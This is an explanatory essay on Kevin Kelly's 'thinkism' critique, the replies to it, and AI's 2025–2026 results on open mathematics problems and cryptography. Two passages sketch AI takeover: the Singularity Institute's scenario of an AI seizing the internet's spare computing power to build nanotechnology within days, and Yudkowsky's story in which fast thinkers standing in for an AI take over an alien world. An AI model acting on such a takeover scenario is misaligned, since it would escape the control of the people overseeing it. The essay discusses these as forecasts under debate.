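# Thinkism: can faster, smarter thinking alone solve hard problems quickly?

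## What thinkism means and why Kevin Kelly rejects it

Thinkism is the belief that a shortage of intelligence is the only thing holding progress back. Someone who believes this expects that soon after an AI much smarter than people appears, it will solve great open problems such as cancer, fusion power and the design of still better AI. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word in 2008 as a criticism.

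Many forecasts about AI depend on whether Kelly was right. If only thought limits the speed of research, a company with a lot of AI could make decades of discoveries in months. If experiments, machines, data and official permissions also limit it, the company would have to wait for them, however clever its AI was. The length of the wait would depend on the problem, since mathematics requires little besides thought, while testing a drug requires patients and usually takes years.

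### Kelly's argument

Kelly made his case in *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium. He was arguing against the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI becomes smarter than people, begins to improve itself and transforms the world faster than anyone can follow. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation founded to help bring that event about, explained the name in a definition reproduced in *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004). According to that definition, models of the future fail once the future contains minds smarter than human ones, just as models of physics fail at the centre of a black hole.

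Kelly saw nothing in the universe or in the human mind that would rule out a machine as smart as a person, and he thought a smarter one was probable too, perhaps well before 2045. He asked his readers to suppose that such a machine appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had predicted the Singularity for that year. Kelly's answer to what would happen the next day was "not much".

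Kelly quotes a scenario published by the Singularity Institute in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, designs artificial proteins within hours, orders them from laboratories by e-mail and has a first working piece of nanotechnology about two days later. Kelly wrote that this confuses intelligence with work. He argued that learning how something works takes a great many experiments, and that thinking harder cannot supply data nobody has collected. His examples were ageing, cancer, nuclear fusion and particle physics. He thought that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particle physics without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells run at their own speed. Kelly used the term "calendar time" for the time a physical process takes, which faster thinking does not shorten.

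People who cite Kelly tend to forget his concession that he had "no doubt" a superhuman AI could speed up science. He hoped the speed-up would be significant, and he expected the AI to ask questions that no human would. But he denied that discoveries would come instantly, by which he meant in the first minute, hour, day or year. He put no figure on the acceleration after that. A threefold speed-up would fit his description, and arguably so would a thirtyfold one, which would be one of the largest events in history.

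Nine years later, in the *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) defined thinkism more sharply, as the fallacy that future progress is "only hindered by a lack of thinking power". Because of the word "only", the definition excludes people who think a lack of intelligence is the largest of several obstacles, and much of the later argument is with them.

Kelly's 2017 essay rejects five assumptions, the last of which is thinkism. The other four concern superhuman intelligence itself: that AI is getting smarter at an exponential rate, that it will be general-purpose, that silicon can reproduce human thought, and that intelligence has no upper limit. In 2008 Kelly had thought a smarter-than-human machine probable, but by 2017 he called the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless, because intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. His objection to thinkism does not depend on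 any of these other claims. If it is correct, it applies even to a machine that beats people at every kind of thinking, which is how Kelly first framed it.

In the second essay, Kelly also applied the charge of thinkism to AI research. In the usual story, an AI smarter than people thinks hard and invents an AI smarter than itself, which does the same, and so on. Kelly replied that creating greater intelligence is another problem that intelligence alone cannot solve, because inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. He had asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI improves exponentially, and Kurzweil wrote back that it improves by levels. Each new level requires exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms, so exponentially growing resources produce new levels at a steady pace. Kelly saw this as almost the opposite of an explosion. Kurzweil concluded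 that his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looked comfortable. Both readings fit the letter, because steady progress can reach the human level on schedule without an explosion. The letter does not settle what happens once AI systems do the work needed to reach the next level.

Kelly closed by allowing that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of singularity is above zero. He still held much the same view in September 2026, when he talked to the podcast host Nils Gilman. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kelly thinks people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. He counts language as one, and no one who lived through its arrival announced it. On an exponential curve every point looks like the moment just before take-off, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen. He finds it "kind of silly" that people expect AI to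 bring either heaven or extinction, with nothing in between. These remarks don't bear on how long any particular problem takes to solve, so Kelly's case on that point still rests on the two older essays.

### The people he was arguing against

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He began his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

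Thinking can produce a machine's design, but someone still has to build and test the machine. Good did not ask how long that would take, and Kelly points to this gap. However, Good gave no timetable for the intelligence explosion in that passage, and he made no promise about cancer.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written in 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. He reasoned that natural selection solves problems by trying out solutions on living animals, while humans can run through the possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he thought, open a gap as large as the one between people and the lower animals. The old rules might disappear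 "in the blink of an eye", and developments that people had expected in a million years would likely come within a century.

The blink of an eye and a century are very different forecasts, and Vinge qualified the first with "perhaps". His analogy also assumes that whoever runs through the possibilities in their head has an accurate picture of the world, and people got their pictures by living in it. Kelly's answer on simulations is roughly that someone has to check the model against the real thing, at the speed the real thing happens.

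Kurzweil argues differently in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He recalls a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he argued that the rate doubles every decade, so that much progress would take only 25 calendar years. This figure is exact if progress runs at twice today's rate for the first decade, four times for the second and eight times for the last five years (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). If the rate climbs smoothly from today's level, the answer is about thirty years.

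Kurzweil was talking about decades. He extends a historical trend that already includes the time spent on lab work, failed prototypes and waiting, because past progress required all of them. The trend may not continue, but his argument does not depend on thinkism. His later forecasts are also gradual. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029, and effective intelligence to increase a billionfold by 2045 as people merge with their machines. Kelly describes Kurzweil as counting on nanotechnology that a superintelligence invented "a few days before", but that timescale comes from the Singularity Institute's scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, made this distinction himself, writing that the kind of Singularity he works on comes from Good's idea and has little to do with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of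 components on a chip.

### Whether Kelly quoted the Singularity Institute fairly

Kelly took both the two-day scenario and his main evidence from the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists among Yudkowsky's writings. The evidence is one sentence, which Kelly says the essay "lets slip," stating that even humans "could probably solve those difficulties" given hundreds of years to think. From this he drew the general doctrine that solving a problem only requires thinking about it smartly enough.

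Yudkowsky's reasoning is more careful than that. In the long passage reprinted in Technology Liberation Front's *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), he argues that nobody can set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do, because any supposed limit might have a simple way round it that people are not clever enough to see. He thinks people can set lower limits, because where they can already see how more or faster human-like intelligence would solve a problem, a smarter mind could probably solve it too, perhaps by another route. He is similarly modest in the sentence Kelly quotes, where he writes "probably" and refers to "those difficulties", meaning particular ones. His two-day scenario also includes laboratories and couriers, since he believed the job would take one quick order of laboratory work as well as thought.

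So the quotation is an unfair summary of the doctrine, but it does expose a real weakness. "Hundreds of years to think about it" could mean centuries of research, including all the experiments people would run in that time. Humans probably could solve a great deal that way, but thinking faster does not supply those experiments. The phrase could also mean centuries of thinking alone. A faster mind could do that in less time, but whether thinking would be enough is the point in dispute. The lower-limit argument shifts from the first meaning to the second, and people still use it. For example, "Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis", a page on the website of Yudkowsky's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them, though Kelly could cite those same delays in his own favour.

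Kelly could also have found a much better quotation in *Staring Into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky announced in a November 1996 mailing-list post (Yudkowsky 1996). Yudkowsky, then seventeen, wrote that there are no hard problems, only problems that are hard at a certain level of intelligence, and that all of them become obvious at a sufficiently higher level. This is thinkism exactly as Kelly defines it. Yudkowsky later treated the matter as something to investigate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability one gets by using thinking ability to make better minds.

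### A strong claim and a moderate one

Both sides conflate a strong claim with a moderate one. The strong claim is that thought alone would solve most hard problems within days or months after superhuman AI arrives. The moderate claim is that research needs other things too, but better thought reduces the need for them so much that progress would still be very fast.

Few people have defended the strong claim without qualification. The young Yudkowsky came closest, though he didn't specify a number of days. The Singularity Institute's scenario includes a number of days, but its claim is slightly weaker because it requires a laboratory as well as thinking. Vinge made a similar claim, but he qualified "blink of an eye" with "perhaps".

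The moderate claim has more defenders and is harder to attack. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Singularity Institute, wrote only that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than all of humanity. They left open how long such systems would need to cure a disease. Today, the research group Forethought expects change so fast that institutions will have no time for slow trial and error. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that superintelligence could solve only some of the resulting problems. Others will arrive before superintelligence does, and some remedies, such as reforming slow institutions, work only if people begin early.

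If cancer and fusion are typical hard problems, Kelly's examples are evidence against the strong claim, but they are much weaker evidence against the moderate one. Kelly and the moderates agree that experiments are necessary and that AI will make research faster. They disagree only about how much faster, which Kelly doesn't try to estimate in either of his essays.

### Anissimov's two questions

The fullest direct reply came from the futurist writer Michael Anissimov in *Think Twice* (2013). He describes thinkism a little differently from Kelly, as the idea that AIs that think *and act* faster than humans would also develop technology faster. Including action brings the view closer to the moderate claim. He then reduces the disagreement to two questions: how hard it is for a given thinker to reach a given conclusion from given evidence, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than humans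 are used to.

On the first point, Anissimov's evidence is mostly historical. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People made lenses at least 2,700 years ago but did not see a cell through one until the seventeenth century. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about thirty bronze gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets, had no equal for about 1,400 years. His remaining example is weaker. He dates knowledge of smallpox inoculation in India to about 750 BC, 2,550 years before vaccination, but he also calls his source an eighth-century text. The text usually cited for this is from the eighth century AD, which would shorten the gap to about a thousand years.

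These cases show that the pieces of a discovery can exist for centuries before anyone puts them together. But Anissimov picked these cases with hindsight, because the materials were there. He himself suggests that Greece may have been too small or too unstable a civilisation to take the gears further, which would not be a failure of intelligence.

Anissimov's other evidence is a perception experiment in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits. He infers that smarter or more specialised thinkers need less evidence, and that science might need much less than people suppose. But the respondents had already seen pictures of Napoleon. Someone who never had could not have named him from a picture of any size. The experiment shows that old evidence can stand in for new evidence. An AI that has read the whole scientific literature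 would benefit from this where the literature contains what it needs to work out an answer, but otherwise it would still need new evidence.

Anissimov's strongest point on this side is about method. Francis Bacon set out the scientific method in 1620, and by 1780 the Industrial Revolution was under way. In Anissimov's account, the method made each new piece of knowledge more useful than before, and there could be undiscovered principles of equal power. He may be right, but his best example of a better way of thinking is a method that relies on experiments, which is awkward for his argument.

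He answers his second question with four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more out of each one, run many at once, and choose the right ones from the start. Laboratory robots were already testing 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Instead of dropping weights from a tower, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, repeating the test thousands of times in the time one tower drop takes. He also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

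He cites the Second World War as a precedent. By his count, people invented radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in those six years, and he estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war. Radar and the jet engine were already well into development before 1939. Even if his estimate is right, the greatest mobilisation of scientists up to that time sped up innovation by a factor of about four. AI could speed it up more, because AI researchers can be copied and never tire, but the precedent supports the moderate claim.

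Near the end, Anissimov goes well beyond his own arguments. He writes that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds rather than months, and asks what a mind running ten million times faster than a human one would be like. Thinking faster would not make that mind's experiments finish sooner, and an experiment that takes one day would seem to it to last about 27,000 years. Anissimov in effect admits this when he writes that physical experiments will still have to verify the models. His reply supports a very confident version of the moderate claim, with large numbers that he does not derive.

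### How long a problem takes

The disagreement fits into one line of arithmetic:

*total time = thinking time / speed-up + number of rounds × time per round*

Thinking time is how long the thinking would take people at their ordinary speed, and the speed-up is how many times faster the AI thinks. A round is one cycle of planning an experiment, running it and learning from the result. The thinking in each round is counted in the first term, so the time per round includes only the wait for the experiment to produce a result.

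Take a project that lasts ten years, three of them thought and seven of them experiment.

| What changes | Thought | Experiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Thought is ten times faster | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years |
| Thought is infinitely fast | 0 | 7 years | 7 years |
| Thought is infinitely fast and halves the rounds | 0 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
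| Thought is infinitely fast and removes 99 rounds in 100 | 0 | 26 days | 26 days |

Thinking faster soon stops saving much time. The first tenfold increase in speed saves 2.7 years, and all further increases combined, even to infinite speed, save less than four months. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers estimates that human-level AI at electronic speed would think a million to a hundred million times faster than people. That would cut the three years of thought to between one second and a minute and a half, but the project would still take seven years.

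The large savings come from running fewer rounds of experiments. Halving the number of rounds saves more time than making thought infinitely fast. If the seven years consist of a thousand rounds of two and a half days each, running Anissimov's ten experiments instead of a thousand would cut the project to about 26 days, consistent with the strong claim that it could take less than a month. But a project that needs any experiment needs at least one round, so if the seven years consist of fourteen six-month rounds, choosing experiments more cleverly can't bring the total below six months.

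Kelly's argument is mainly about how long each round of experiments takes. Calendar time, slow cells and the need to build a collider all make a round longer. His critics mostly argue about the number of rounds. Anissimov says that better thinkers need less evidence and choose better experiments, which means they need fewer rounds. This can be true even if Kelly is right about how slow cells are. Running experiments in parallel also reduces the number of rounds, as long as the experiments are independent. The robot's 1,536 tests count as one round, but more machines don't help a chemist who needs today's result to plan tomorrow's test.

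Kelly writes that defeating death will take "many generations of experiments" on living organisms. He argues that each round of experiments is slow, but he only asserts that many rounds are needed, and this is the claim his critics have most reason to question. At a million times human speed, an AI could do a thousand years of thinking between experiments in about nine hours, so it could plan each experiment far more thoroughly than any human team ever has. How many rounds this would save depends on how much of the answer is already implicit in the evidence people have collected. Nobody knows how much that is for cancer. In mathematics, a proof needs no laboratory, so the second term of the sum nearly vanishes.

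## Open problems in mathematics, 2025 to 2026

If thinkism is true anywhere, it should be true in mathematics. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI went from winning medals in a school competition to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that this put them level with the world's best secondary-school pupils. But Olympiad problems have known answers. AI's first successes with open problems were mostly on questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two enthusiasts in their early twenties announced on Christmas morning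 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading researchers, and described the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Scientific American called the challenge's overall results lukewarm.

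The first historically important result came on 20 May, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model built a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the question. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Claude Fable 5 had found it, as Adamczewski and Bloom record in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

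OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August. On 8 September it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As Scientific American explained, the proof shows that the equations sometimes predict an infinite speed, which no real fluid can reach. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems.

Anthropic reported on 10 August, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related bound. Just over three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis.

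### One proof from idea to certificate

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers, and the points where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. Riemann proposed that all these zeros, apart from some that mathematicians already understand, have a real part of exactly one half. The closer the zeros lie to that line, the better the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a number *x*. One of OpenAI's October results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, so the estimate is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower this to roughly the square root of *x*. For the primes below 10^16, the possible error would fall from about 10^14 to about 10^8.

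Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He chose which avenues to explore, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that he started in an easier setting and steered towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was therefore a collaboration between human and machine, at least in the early weeks.

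They published the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Each step of a Lean proof must follow logically from definitions, earlier steps or theorems in Mathlib, a large shared library. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Authors must mark any gap with the word "sorry", so anyone can search for gaps. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's ten August proofs contained none.

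Alpöge's proof ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib announced that they had compiled every file and confirmed that the final statement matched Riemann's hypothesis and the proof used no extra unproven assumptions. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

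Lean greatly reduces what people have to read. The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has 199 pages, but the statement in Lean takes nine lines, and a specialist who trusts the checker needs to examine only those lines and the definitions they use. If the statement is wrong, though, a valid proof settles the wrong question. This happened on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers have their AI agents work on mathematics. The site reported 2,616 solved problems within days of its launch in late November, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* found that some agents had correctly proved badly stated versions. Many of the other problems were minor.

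Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most research. Mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the length of the human version the de Bruijn factor. Large projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). AI now also does that work. This fits the moderate claim, since a proof also needs reliable checking, and better AI has made checking much less laborious.

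### Ten results for about $2,000

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results released on 1 August. They include tighter limits on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional spaces, and the first example of a group, a kind of algebraic structure, that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. People used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean certificates.

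OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. This covers only the tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, at the rates for its model Sol. It excludes the cost of the manuscripts, the certificates, developing Astra and failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

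Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, which was already on the market, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five of them within a day. Existing models could therefore have produced at least some of the August results if someone had asked. But Alpöge, unlike OpenAI, already knew the problems were solvable, and knowing which problems are solvable is a large part of the work.

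Some mathematicians were angry about the release. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI presented as its own. The key step in the group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade, but later changed the wording.

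The complaint about credit is fair, but the same facts help Kelly's critics. The group theory result is a stronger example than Anissimov's hot-air balloon, because the pieces had been in print for seven years and specialists were still looking for the answer. In a similar case in October, the mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). The trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another field.

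Nobody is sure how much of the later work only recombined known ideas, an approach that can go only as far as those ideas allow. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognised many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance he saw "completely different ingredients" in the full Riemann proof. Days after the Riemann announcement, Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement from 1979 about what computers cannot calculate efficiently. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools used in that proof.

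### How much faster problems are falling

djbinder tried to measure the change in December 2026 by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The new rate is therefore sixteen times the old record and more than sixty times the old average. Some people suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, but djbinder found no sign of it: among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

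Counting mentions favours famous problems, and those that other papers take as assumptions, over questions that specialists care about but seldom name. AI companies also have most to gain from famous problems, so the share may be lower among obscure ones. One proof can settle several related problems. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers a more general form, so a list with separate entries for the two would count one discovery twice. The total also depends on which announced solutions one accepts. But even if a third of the 32 were removed for such reasons, the remaining 21 would be five times the previous record for a year, in half the time.

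### Cheap attempts and quick checks

In the formula for how long a problem takes, a round in mathematics means trying a proof and checking it. Each step takes hours or days, and neither has to wait for a physical process outside the computer. Rounds can also run in parallel. *Wiskundigen slaan alarm* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) reports that OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and that checking the solution took another 17. One agent would have needed about a hundred years to work the same total number of hours.

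The method can be very simple. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* described an agent that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. It also reports that a basic program that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest problems.

Announcements of successes reveal little about how often AI fails. The mathematician Terence Tao complained of this in a 2026 lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test in response. Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI models tried each of them with a budget of $300 and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

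OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model tried for its October release. The model attempted about 4,000 and produced results on 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counts 63 per cent of those results (about 234) as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Fully solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
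| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Adamczewski and Bloom's test | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

The rows can't be read as steady improvement, because the problems and budgets differ. The table also omits nine forgotten solutions that DeepMind found in old papers during its January run. But in every row, AI failed to produce a full solution about 95% of the time or more.

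Failure on this scale matters little when each attempt is cheap, but a laboratory could not work this way if each attempt took a year. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for an average October result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

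The October results were checked less completely than in August, with only 42 per cent coming with a full Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

### Where computing power matters too

The hardest problems cost far more. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian radio, Port gives an estimate of at least $10 million in computing and electricity for the Navier–Stokes proof. That is 5,000 times the stated cost of all ten August results. Several equally famous problems were still open in late November, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. They include the Hodge conjecture and P versus NP, which is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

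Some questions call for a long search as well as a good idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. The research group Epoch AI includes finding curves of large rank in its collection of open problems whose answers a program can check. *Quanta* reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, and finding more record curves cannot prove that they do.

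The records for breaking RSA keys show the role of machines more clearly. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition had reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic had reached 896 bits with Claude sixteen days later. The agents made the calculation cheaper by adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, but they still needed machines to run it and used idle ones. Weis said that many organisations could now break 1,024-bit keys, provided they own data centres full of such chips.

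### Weaknesses in working cryptography

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

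Anthropic had found other cryptographic weaknesses in the summer with its model Claude Mythos Preview, after spending $100,000 on tokens (Willison, 2026). Neither discovery needed a laboratory, and the second has already led both companies to bring forward their own move to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027. So even the discoverers, who know exactly what is wrong, may need several months to replace the cryptography in their own systems. Other organisations have to do the same, and many have fewer engineers.

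### What counts as solved

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected that AI companies treat solutions as the goal, while mathematicians value them as a proxy for understanding. The proxy used to work because people had to understand a proof to find it, but a Lean certificate can now show that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it.

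The medallists warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Their statement has since gathered more than 8,000 signatures, according to Welingelichte Kringen. Tao, who published it on his blog, compared the companies to a guest who tips raw carcasses onto the dinner table and declares the food problem solved. Members of the new Association for Human Mathematics have pledged to do research entirely without AI.

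Aaronson agrees that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better, but he is impatient with the Association's complaint that nobody had asked for the October proofs. He imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had wanted his strange new identities. Aaronson expects that if people come to understand the ideas in the 372 sets of papers, they will find new uses for them, some practical. The medallists hold a similar view, though Aaronson allows that people could also leave the understanding to AI.

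Mathematicians had argued in August about whether people would be able to follow such proofs at all. Elliot Glazer thought that powerful mathematics would always contain parts that people can understand. Daniel Litt agreed but feared that nobody would bother to understand them.

The early evidence favours Glazer, though the work takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what the proof was, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Within weeks, others had cut the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 and then to 76,000, and some Fields medallists were beginning to understand the argument, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on the quantum problem that Astra solved in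 August, thought he could perhaps check the calculations in an afternoon but would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach.

The two sides therefore mean different things by "solved". The people Kelly criticized promised answers, and someone with cancer wants a treatment that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. By that standard, thinkism has done very well in mathematics, where AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in four days and the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks. Most of the work on these problems remains by the medallists' standard, and it will go only as fast as people can read, unless AI speeds that up too.

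AI can build on its own results despite the gap, and four other papers in the October release already cite the quasi-Riemann proof. But the gap can leave people unaware of everything a result proves. On 24 November, OpenAI published a long paper on how quickly computers can multiply matrices. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two outside researchers noticed that one of the paper's intermediate steps answered a separate question about the size of computer circuits, open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not mentioned this, and one of the researchers, Or Zamir, said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed.

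## Deriving the laws of physics from little data

A theory in physics, unlike a proof in mathematics, needs data because it has to describe the universe that exists. A physicist who has helped to train AI models points out in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a theory can be consistent and beautiful and still describe some other universe. People have already collected a great deal of data, so the number of new experiments an AI would need depends on how much a better thinker could learn from the old ones. Anissimov thought that better thinkers would need much less evidence than people do, and Yudkowsky had made a far bolder claim five years earlier.

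### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after a month and a half, when people have recorded 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte.

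Physicists and cryptographers work on this for ten years. Their best theory is that the bits form a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture fits this theory. The third forces a major correction because it shows how the objects' motion changes, but the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. Much later, the humans work out how the aliens think and take over their world. The whole process takes half a billion years of human time, during which only three days pass for the aliens.

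In the story, the humans stand for an AI and the slow aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information his senses gave him. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He added that it might rank Newton's older theory higher, but it would be directly considering general relativity. One frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

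### Measuring evidence in bits

The claim depends on a way of measuring evidence. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose that every theory under consideration predicts either yes or no, and that the theories predicting yes have a combined probability *p*. If the answer is yes, it eliminates the rest, with probability 1 − *p*. If the answer is no, it eliminates *p*. On average it eliminates

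*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question eliminates at most half of the candidate theories, and it eliminates half only when yes and no are equally likely. A surprising answer can eliminate more. If each bit halves the number of theories, 27 bits are enough to pick one out of 100 million, since 2^27 is about 134 million.

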